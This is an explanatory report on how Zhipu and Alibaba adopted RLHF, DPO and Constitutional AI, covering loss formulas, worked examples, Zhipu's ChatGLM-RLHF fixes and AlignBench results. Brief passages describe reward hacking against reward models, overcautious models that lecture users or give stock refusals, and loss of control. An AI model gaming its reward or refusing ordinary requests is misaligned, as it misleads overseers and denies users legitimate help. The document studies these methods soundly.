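# How Chinese AI developers have used published Western alignment methods

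## RLHF, DPO and Constitutional AI, and what counts as adopting them

An alignment method is a training technique meant to make an AI model behave as its developers or users intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and Constitutional AI are three common methods in work on language models. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Stanford University described them in papers published in 2022 and 2023. Chinese developers read those papers, but people disagree about the effect. The papers may have made Chinese models more capable, safer, or both, or they may have mattered less than one would expect from the citations.

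Three Chinese developers come up most often in the argument. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the ChatGLM and GLM models. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group, uses the name Qwen for both its model family and the team that builds it. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose R1 reasoning model drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

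All three methods are part of post-training, which begins after a model has learned to predict text. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

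### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarization, before OpenAI applied it to instructions of every kind. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The later steps use comparisons of model outputs, which are often easier to collect than expert answers.

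To collect them, OpenAI showed its contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the lot. Four answers give six pairs, nine give 36. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

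where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a person picks the preferred answer, and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped the loss would be 1.31. Only the difference counts, so the scores have no natural zero, and OpenAI simply shifted them until the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

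Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model in training (the "policy", in the jargon) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, in steps of limited size. No person reads these answers. That is the economy of the method and also its weak point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and it does so best on answers like those in its own training data. A policy that wanders far enough will find text that scores well and reads badly, which is one form of reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

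$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

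The penalty's practical importance is less clear than textbook accounts suggest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's first large RLHF study, used a coefficient of only 0.001. Because the divergence was typically below 100, the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary. They did find the over-optimization that the penalty is meant to prevent. They split their comparison data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training consistently gave higher scores.

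OpenAI's results explain why RLHF spread. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and they preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", but mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered most of the loss. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found a steep alignment tax in small models and none in large ones. RLHF improved the scores of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on questions posed without worked examples, and it improved programming scores in models already trained on code. Both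 companies presented RLHF from the beginning as a way to make a product more useful as well as better behaved.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF in this form is laborious because the developer has to train a reward model, run it while the policy generates new text, and tune a reinforcement learning algorithm that is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), a paper from Stanford, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

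Their derivation is short. The RLHF objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the drift, has an exact solution. The best possible policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

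$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The pairwise loss of the reward model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it drops out. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

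It is the reward-model loss again, with the policy's own probabilities standing in for the reward.

A single preference pair shows how the DPO loss works with $\beta$ at 0.1. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability that the starting model gave it, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, which becomes 0.3 when multiplied by $\beta$. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is 0.574, the loss falls to about 0.55. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.85. The size of each correction also depends on the error, so this pair has a weight of 0.43 when the order is right and 0.57 when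 it is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO for any given amount of drift from the starting model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. On dialogue, DPO matched or beat a method that uses far more computation, generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The paper left open whether DPO would work in models orders of magnitude larger and whether it also suffers from over-optimization.

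DPO is attractive to developers elsewhere because it needs little beyond a set of labelled pairs, a copy of the starting model and a loss function that fits on one line. Developers can also use pairs that someone else collected. The dialogue experiment in the DPO paper used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected for its own RLHF work and released.

### Constitutional AI

RLHF and DPO both leave open where the comparisons come from. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human comparisons about harm with comparisons that a language model makes according to written principles. The Anthropic team wrote 16 principles for each of the method's two stages and called the collection a constitution.

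The critique-and-revision stage starts with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF solely to be helpful. The researchers give it a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then prompt it to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the idea. The researchers ran this cycle four times on each of 182,831 prompts, most of them machine-written, and drew a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

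In the AI-feedback stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one principle, and chooses between the answers in a multiple-choice format. One principle, for example, favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers use the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to options A and B as the label, because graded labels worked much better than yes-or-no ones. They then train a reward model on these AI comparisons about harm together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the rest of the procedure is standard RLHF. Constitutional AI as published therefore replaces human labels for harm but still relies on them for helpfulness.

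In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that gave an explanation over evasive ones, while the older labels used to train the comparison models probably rewarded evasion. Training for too long also produced models that lectured users or ended replies by assuring them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

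A developer can adopt all of Constitutional AI or only part of it, such as the self-critique, the AI judge, or the idea of writing the rules down. *Principle-based training* is the broader term for any training in which written principles or rubrics guide how answers are produced or judged. Constitutional AI is one form of it, so a Chinese technical report that describes training with a rubric is not necessarily describing Constitutional AI.

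### The labels decide what the method is for

In the formulas above, the preferred answer $y_w$ is whichever answer the labeller, human or machine, picked, and no term represents safety. The same methods can train a model to write better code or to refuse requests, depending on whether the labeller prefers correct code or refusals.

Anthropic's experiments show that training for helpfulness can conflict with training for harmlessness. In the helpful-and-harmless study, Bai and colleagues collected two separate sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer, which then counted as the worse of the pair. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance at identifying the better answers in the other. The later Constitutional AI experiments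 found a similar conflict in the finished assistants. Bai and colleagues trained models with the same RLHF algorithm but different comparisons. A model trained for helpfulness alone grew more harmful as training went on, probably because it became more willing to help with dangerous requests, while a model trained on both kinds of comparison grew less harmful.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI state openly that they had contractors prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. As a result, InstructGPT follows most harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. They add that the same technique could train a model to refuse, but they left this for later work. Even small habits of the labellers affect the model. The contractors were told to reward humility about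 what one can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT, when asked about a cannonball fired into a pumpkin at high speed, replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

All of this also applies to DPO, since it optimizes the same objective as RLHF on the same kind of preference pairs. The DPO paper evaluated its models on sentiment, summary quality and helpfulness. It did not measure harmlessness, although it used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset.

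Constitutional AI's published principles are about harm, but they are text, so developers can easily replace them. Bai and colleagues expected that the method could change a model's tone, persona or answers to particular categories of questions, and they thought developers should adapt the principles to where a model will operate. They also warned that making behaviour easier to control makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". A developer could replace the principle about a wise and friendly person with one that favours the answer more in line with a government's content rules, and the method would work in exactly the same way.

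A developer can adopt a method without adopting its inventors' preferences. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for about 40 contract labellers, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A Chinese developer that runs RLHF hires its own labellers and writes its own instructions, so one has to examine its labels to learn what it used the method for.

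### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a Chinese developer "uses Western alignment research" rest on evidence of very different strength. Four grades cover most of it.

A **citation** proves that researchers knew of a paper and thought it worth listing, but not that they used its method in training. Researchers cite work to contrast it with their own as readily as to credit it. Bai and colleagues, for example, cite InstructGPT as closely related to their helpful-and-harmless assistant, then list the differences, including that their own procedure has no supervised stage. A missing citation is also weak evidence that a method wasn't used, since developers can leave whatever they like out of a technical report.

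A **described use** is a developer's statement that it trained a named model with the method. Developers have little reason to invent such a claim. The more useful descriptions also specify which answers counted as preferred, who or what chose them, and how many preference pairs there were. A sentence such as "we then applied DPO" does not show whether the pairs were about mathematics or safety.

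A developer's statement that it used a method does not show that the method had any effect. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model, which others had trained with RLHF on Anthropic's data, as a PPO baseline for their dialogue experiment. The model would count as a case of RLHF adoption, but they could find no prompt or setting at which it beat an ordinary pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters.

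A **measured effect** requires a comparison with and without the method, with everything else equal. The cleanest comparison is an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component. Ablations can show that a component matters less than it seems to. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique in Constitutional AI and prompted the model directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones hardly changed. Before-and-after comparisons are much weaker when they are loosely controlled, because developers usually change several things at once. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the version of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant trained on weekly batches of new feedback, but that version also had about 20% more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal amounts of data and identical settings, and the advantage remained. A result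 of that quality shows that the method improved one measure in one model, according to the developer. It doesn't extend to other measures, so a gain in helpfulness after DPO is not evidence about harm.

An **independent check** is a test of the released model by someone outside the company. It is the only grade that does not depend on the developer's word, and it outranks the other three as evidence of how a model behaves. It is nearly useless for explaining why the model behaves that way, because the tester does not see the training. A model may refuse a request because of RLHF, because the developer filtered the training text, or because a separate program screens the conversation.

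The grades therefore do not form a single scale. To show that a borrowed method made a particular Chinese model safer, one would want both an ablation measuring the method's effect on a safety test and an outside test confirming that the released model behaves as reported.

### Three outcomes

"Safer" needs taking apart as well, because three different things could have improved.

*Capability* is what a model can do, such as solve problems, write code and carry out instructions. How often people prefer a model's answers is mostly a measure of capability, though people also favor answers that are long, confident or polite.

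*Refusal of prohibited content* means that the model declines to produce what a law or a company's policy forbids. Depending on who wrote the rules, this may include bomb recipes, pornography, insults to ethnic groups or criticism of a ruling party. Refusal is easy to train. Bai and colleagues observe that to score very well on hostile prompts, a model only has to learn to recognize them and give a stock reply that it can't answer. Some of their early models overused such replies and recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure.

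*Safety against dangerous misuse or loss of control* is a harder standard. Misuse here means someone getting serious help with something like a biological weapon or a major cyberattack by rephrasing, lying and trying again. Loss of control means the system acts against the people who are supposed to direct it.

A refusal to explain how to make anthrax might count as evidence of either refusal or safety, so published refusal rates are easy to over-read. One plain question is enough to test refusal, but testing safety takes a long campaign by a skilled attacker, and a model that passes the first test can fail the second. The methods' inventors did not claim to have achieved safety in this sense. Bai and colleagues described making a model essentially immune to attack as a remaining problem and a major motive for the Constitutional AI work. The reward models in the earlier Anthropic study were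 also easy to fool. One scored a fluent but subtly false account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

RLHF bears even less directly on loss of control. Ouyang and colleagues say that their work on present systems does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They argue that it is still useful because RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems, and because experience with real models shows which techniques hold up. This is a reasonable case for treating RLHF as safety research, but a much weaker one for treating every company that runs RLHF as a contributor to safety, since a company can use it solely to make a better chatbot.

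## How Zhipu trained ChatGLM on human feedback

Zhipu put its chatbot ChatGLM online on 14 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ChatGLM*, their account of the model family, developers Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) say that ChatGPT gave them a further reason to try supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They wrote most of the example answers for the first generation themselves, and were only starting to work out how to apply RLHF.

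A year later, *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) described the system that Zhipu and Tsinghua researchers had built since. Its models run the chatglm.cn website and the phone apps, so the paper documents RLHF in a live commercial service. The researchers say that almost all earlier open work on PPO had used small models or updated only a fraction of the parameters.

Zhipu followed InstructGPT's sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training, and PPO with a drift penalty, and used the same formula for the reward-model loss. It also took the loss function from the DPO paper. DPO's main advantage is that it doesn't need a reward model, but Zhipu still trains one and uses its scores to decide which answers form a training pair. Hou and colleagues argue that this scales better because the company can make new pairs without new annotation.

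Anthropic's influence is less clear. Hou and colleagues cite the helpful-and-harmless study and the Constitutional AI paper when they explain what RLHF is for, and they share Anthropic's vocabulary of helpfulness and harmlessness. But they cite Constitutional AI only as background, and describe no written constitution, self-critique or AI judge in training.

### One label for helpfulness and safety

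Zhipu gathered prompts that reflected what its users ask for, sorted them by intention and used a classifier to remove the unusable ones. A request for a three-day Beijing itinerary on a budget under 5,000 counts as a good prompt, while a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number counts as a bad one because no model can answer it.

Annotators then saw a prompt with two answers and chose the better one, following guidelines on helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness covered meeting every requirement of the prompt, accuracy, logical consistency and fluent language, so switching from Chinese into English counted against an answer. Safety covered harmful or toxic content, along with "content that could potentially provoke controversy". That phrase is broad and in China could easily include politics, though Hou and colleagues give no examples. After removing ties and circular preferences (A over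 B, B over C, C over A), Zhipu had 221,866 comparisons, from dialogues that averaged 2.4 turns.

Zhipu's annotators weighed helpfulness and safety together and recorded a single choice. If one answer gave full instructions for something risky and the other politely declined, two careful annotators could disagree, and the label would show only which answer was chosen. Anthropic had labelled the two aims separately and could see that they conflicted, but nobody can check for this in Zhipu's labels. Safety probably decided few of the comparisons anyway, because the procedure selects for ordinary, answerable requests.

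### What the published recipe left out

Much of the ChatGLM-RLHF paper is about things that went wrong when Zhipu ran the recipe at scale.

People tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score length instead of content. To prevent this, Zhipu sorted its comparison pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each bucket so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. For example, in a bucket of 1,000 pairs where one answer is about 100 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one), the longer answer might win 700 times. Always picking the longer answer would then be right 70% of the time before balancing but only half the time afterwards, so the reward model could lower its loss only by learning from other differences between the answers.

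The reward model's scores also swung widely during training, and the pairwise loss does nothing to pin down their absolute level. Hou and colleagues added a term that penalizes large scores:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = r(x,y_w)^2 + r(x,y_l)^2$$

For scores of 1.5 and 0.5 the penalty is 2.5. For 101.5 and 100.5, which have the same pairwise loss, it is over 20,000.

This keeps scores near zero without making them comparable between prompts. A mediocre poem may score higher than a correct piece of mathematics, simply because the reward model scores poems generously. Before PPO began, Zhipu therefore had the model write one reference answer, $y_{\text{ref}}$, to each prompt, and during training it rewarded only the improvement on that answer:

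$$r_{\text{total}} = \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the fine-tuned starting model. Ignoring the drift penalty, a poem that scores 3.0 against a reference of 3.2 now gets −0.2, while a mathematics answer that scores 0.5 against a reference of −0.5 gets +1. The subtraction removes noise unrelated to the answer without changing which answer to a given prompt is best. OpenAI had shifted all its scores by a single constant, while Zhipu in effect shifts them separately for every prompt.

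The reference reward is the only one of these additions that Hou and colleagues tested by leaving it out. Reward rose similarly in both runs, but with the reference it started near zero, which they credit with steadier training. They also write that the run *without* the reference drifted less from the starting model, "as expected". That would count against their technique, so they may have swapped the two runs in that sentence. The curves show reward and drift, neither of which measures whether the answers improved.

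RLHF also weakened some of the model's skills. During fine-tuning it had learned to introduce itself as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid JSON, a data format that other software can read only if the syntax is correct. To address this, Zhipu kept training the model on a small set of human-written answers for particular tasks while PPO ran. Hou and colleagues say that earlier studies paid this problem little attention. That is a bit unfair to OpenAI, which used a similar remedy for the alignment tax in InstructGPT, with general text instead of targeted examples.

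Zhipu also had to divide the work among processors differently for PPO than for fine-tuning. Generating answers takes up more than 80% of PPO training time, and the usual way of splitting a large model across machines, layer by layer, leaves many processors idle during generation. Even with this change, a PPO run on a 32-billion-parameter model occupied 8 to 16 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 processors, for two to three days. DPO avoids the generation step because it trains on existing answers, so Zhipu could run it on the same setup as fine-tuning.

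Zhipu needed these fixes to turn a published objective into a product, though none of them is a new idea about alignment. A company that had only read the InstructGPT paper would have had to work out most of them itself. The single ablation does not show how much each fix contributed.

### What the comparisons measured

Zhipu compared the models trained with DPO and PPO to the fine-tuned (SFT) models on AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10, using a reference answer for comparison.

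| AlignBench category | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B PPO | 6B SFT | 6B DPO | 6B PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 | 4.80 | 5.64 | 5.93 |
| Advanced Chinese | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 | 5.17 | 4.60 | 5.08 |
| Fundamental language | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 | 5.21 | 4.94 | 5.28 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 | 2.71 | 3.41 | 3.57 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 | 6.72 | 6.85 | 7.13 |
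| Open question answering | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 | 6.55 | 7.29 | 6.84 |
| Role-play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 | 6.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 |
| Logical reasoning | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 | 4.02 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| **Overall** | **6.37** | **6.68** | **6.75** | **4.58** | **4.80** | **4.90** |

Overall scores rose for all four trained models, with PPO slightly ahead of DPO, but each model's scores fell in some categories. In the 32B model, professional knowledge fell under both methods, advanced Chinese fell under DPO, and mathematics fell by only 0.02 under PPO. In the 6B model, advanced Chinese and logic fell under both methods, fundamental language fell under DPO, and role-play fell under PPO.

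Hou and colleagues conclude that their reward model suits creative tasks better than reasoning, because human preferences lean towards style and format. The large gains in writing and open-ended questions fit this conclusion, but the logic scores fit it less well, since PPO raised the 32B model's logic score by 0.60, slightly more than it raised the role-play score.

As a judge, GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher scores, and the 32B model's answers grew from an average of 306 tokens to 411 after DPO and 380 after PPO, despite the balancing. Some of the improvement may therefore come only from the added length. The 6B model gives a cleaner comparison because its answers became about 7% shorter after PPO, yet its overall score still rose from 4.58 to 4.90. This is the paper's best sign that RLHF did something other than lengthen the answers.

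The figure in the paper's abstract, "on average 15% more wins", comes from a separate test in which human judges compared the 32B model before and after PPO. The test used 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight areas, with two judges for each. The PPO model won 30% of the comparisons, the fine-tuned model won 15%, and 55% were ties, so the gain is 15 percentage points. The PPO model won 40% to 8% in creative writing but only 16% to 14% in mathematics, a difference equivalent to one question out of 50. In programming it won 22% to 6%, but the questions were practical ones, such as how to set up the software package Anaconda on Linux, and Hou and colleagues say that their reward model still struggles to spot mistakes in code.

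The reward models provided a fairly weak training signal. On a test set of human-labelled pairs, the 32B model matched the human labels 65% of the time and the 6B model 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This is a measured effect in the sense set out earlier, because the tests compare a fine-tuned model with the same model after one more training stage, although Zhipu ran them itself. The effect is on quality, and no result in the paper measures safety separately. Neither AlignBench's eight categories nor the eight areas of the human test include safety, and the reward model's accuracy is a single number for all preferences together. Hou and colleagues nevertheless write that the pipeline makes ChatGLM's answers safer. It may well have, because annotators considered safety among other things, but readers cannot tell from the paper by how much, or whether a gain in helpfulness hid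 a loss in safety.

### From GLM-4 to GLM-5.3

GLM-4, Zhipu's flagship in the first half of 2024, used the same methods. Zeng and colleagues write that most of the alignment came from fine-tuning, and that RLHF helped with refusals, safety, the mixing of Chinese and English, and coherence over several turns. Annotators now scored answers on several dimensions, including safety. Zhipu could in principle have used these scores to separate safety from the other dimensions, but the report includes no comparison of GLM-4 before and after RLHF.

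To make ChatGLM safer, Zhipu removed blacklisted web pages and text with sensitive keywords before training, checked each alignment example for risks, and had a red team try to provoke unsafe answers. Human annotators rewrote the harmful answers, and Zhipu trained the model on the corrected versions.

The GLM-4 report gives results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering ethics, law, health, privacy, offensiveness and bias. GLM-4 scored 87.2, close to Claude 3 Opus at 87.5 and below the original GPT-4 at 89.7. The researchers used a Chinese subset without the highly sensitive questions, because the providers' own filters might have blocked those and distorted the comparison. That reason is fair, but the exclusion also removed the questions on which Chinese and American models would probably differ most. Zeng and colleagues describe physical health as GLM-4's weak spot against the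 GPT-4 family, but in their own figures GLM-4 beat both versions of GPT-4 Turbo on physical health and trailed all three GPT-4 models on unfairness and bias, scoring 66.0 against their 73 to 75.

SafetyBench also tests whether a model can recognise a safe answer more than how it behaves. A model can pick the right option in a question about poisons and still explain how to make a poison when a user asks.

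By 2025 the centre of Zhipu's post-training had moved. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model for agents, reasoning and coding, and most of its reinforcement learning uses tasks with answers that a program can check. In place of PPO, Zhipu adopted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant that DeepSeek developed. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each one counts as good or bad relative to the group:

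$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If 8 of 32 answers are correct and correctness earns a reward of 1, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The group average serves the same purpose as Zhipu's reference answer did in 2024. Zhipu also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A plausible reason is that a program that checks arithmetic is much harder to exploit than a reward model with 65% accuracy.

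Zhipu still used human feedback to train GLM-4.5, but as one of several sources. A later stage, called general RL, combines fixed rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and scores that an AI assigns according to rubrics. Zhipu used only about 5,000 prompts for the broadest part of that stage. Annotators still gave a single preference after considering instruction following, safety and factual correctness. Zhipu calls the AI scoring "RLAIF" (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a term from the Constitutional AI paper. The rubrics differ according to whether a question has a correct answer, and the report describes no constitution about harm, so the method resembles Constitutional AI only as a general kind of principle-based training.

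GLM-4.5 scored 89.9 on SafetyBench, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored 90.5. Its lowest category score was still bias, at 77.4. The overall score is higher than GLM-4's, but GLM-4 was tested on the filtered Chinese subset, so comparing them doesn't show that the model improved. The report's ablations compare training schedules, loss calculations and data sources on mathematics, science and code, but none isolates the effect of human feedback or safety training.

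The general stage in *GLM-5* (2026) has three stated aims: basic correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on particular tasks. Safety is not among them, and the eight benchmarks that open the paper all concern agents, reasoning or coding. People now also write example answers for this stage, because training only on machine-written text had made the style more verbose and formulaic. Each new stage of reinforcement learning can still erode skills learned in earlier ones, so Zhipu adds a final round of distillation, in which the finished model learns to match earlier versions on the tasks they were good at.

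In August 2026 Zhipu showed how much capability, including offensive cybersecurity skill, now comes from post-training, the stage that began as a way to make chatbots match people's preferences. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but its post-training used more tasks, training environments and computing power. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and that cybersecurity skills grew faster than it had expected. Zhipu released the weights about two weeks after launch and says it spent that time on safety evaluation and hardening, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026).

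### Talk of superalignment

Superalignment is OpenAI's name for work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with a four-year target and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then.

Zhipu picked up the term "superalignment" quickly. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and a Tsinghua researcher, put "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment" under the heading "GLM-4.5 and Beyond" in *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, his slides for the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference. The slide gives no method, and his closing summary names GLM-4.5 and two other projects but not superalignment. GLM-4.5 came out the following year, and the safety evaluation in its report was SafetyBench.

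The closest thing to a published follow-up came from university researchers. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask how to keep superhuman models safe and aligned with human values. Tang is a co-author, and Minlie Huang also worked on ChatGLM-RLHF. But it is a position paper that doesn't describe how any GLM model was trained, and its listed affiliations are Tsinghua and another Chinese university, not Zhipu. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was more skeptical of the premise. He considered superintelligence too vague a concept to put a date on, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025).

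Tang returned to the subject in a July 2026 letter to employees about a plan to put research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term revenue. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that Tang listed "extreme safety governance" as one of four technical priorities, alongside long tasks, autonomous agents and fully self-training. Tang also identified mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions, as a major direction for safety research. A statement of intent is weaker evidence than even a citation, though outsiders could check Zhipu's interpretability results if the company published them.

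## How Alibaba trained Qwen with DPO and written principles

Alibaba's Qwen team started with the same method as Zhipu. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which covers the first generation of models, cites OpenAI's InstructGPT paper as the source for using a reward model and PPO after supervised fine-tuning. Within a year the team had switched from PPO to DPO and added a procedure it calls "constitutional feedback", as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Qwen2 Technical Report*. Qwen2 is a family of five models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba released the weights for anyone to download.

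### The first Qwen models

In 2023 Alibaba fine-tuned its Qwen models on annotated conversations, including some about violence, bias and pornography. It then trained a reward model, first on a very large set of comparisons, a step the team credits to Anthropic, and then on higher-quality comparisons in which annotators scored Qwen's own answers.

The second round raised the reward model's accuracy in predicting the choices of Alibaba's annotators from 62.7% to 74.8% on one test set, but lowered its accuracy on a set of Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons from 76.5% to 74.0%. The *Qwen Technical Report* gives results on seven such sets, which cover helpfulness, summaries, forum answers and steps in mathematical solutions, but not harm.

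To limit the alignment tax, Alibaba copied OpenAI's method of mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. The team found that the drift penalty alone protected scores on common sense and reading, so the extra text mattered mainly for code and mathematics. The method needed far more ordinary text than PPO data. Giving that text too much weight held back the alignment training, while giving it too little hardly reduced the tax.

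In the human evaluation, three annotators ranked the models' answers to each of 300 Chinese instructions on helpfulness, informativeness, validity and similar qualities. The 14-billion-parameter model did clearly better after RLHF than after fine-tuning alone, though it stayed behind GPT-4. This is therefore a measured effect on quality, like Zhipu's.

### DPO in two stages

For Qwen2 the team wanted "scalable alignment with minimal human annotation". People ranked some answers, but most of the methods for making preference pairs did not need a person to compare them. In mathematics, a solution that reached the right result became the preferred answer and one that did not became the rejected answer. In programming, code that passed its tests was preferred. For instructions with a checkable constraint, a model wrote a small program to check it. If a user asks for a description of Hangzhou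 in under 100 words, the program counts the words, and a 90-word answer is preferred to a 140-word one. Yang and colleagues call the whole stage RLHF, although much of the feedback came from answer keys and software.

The offline stage applies DPO to a fixed set of these pairs. Because the set stays the same as the model changes, after a few thousand updates the model may make mistakes that appear in none of the pairs.

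The online stage deals with this by making new pairs during training. The current model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them to pick the best and the worst. If four answers score 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.8, those at 2.1 and −0.8 become a DPO pair and the other two are discarded. The updated model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

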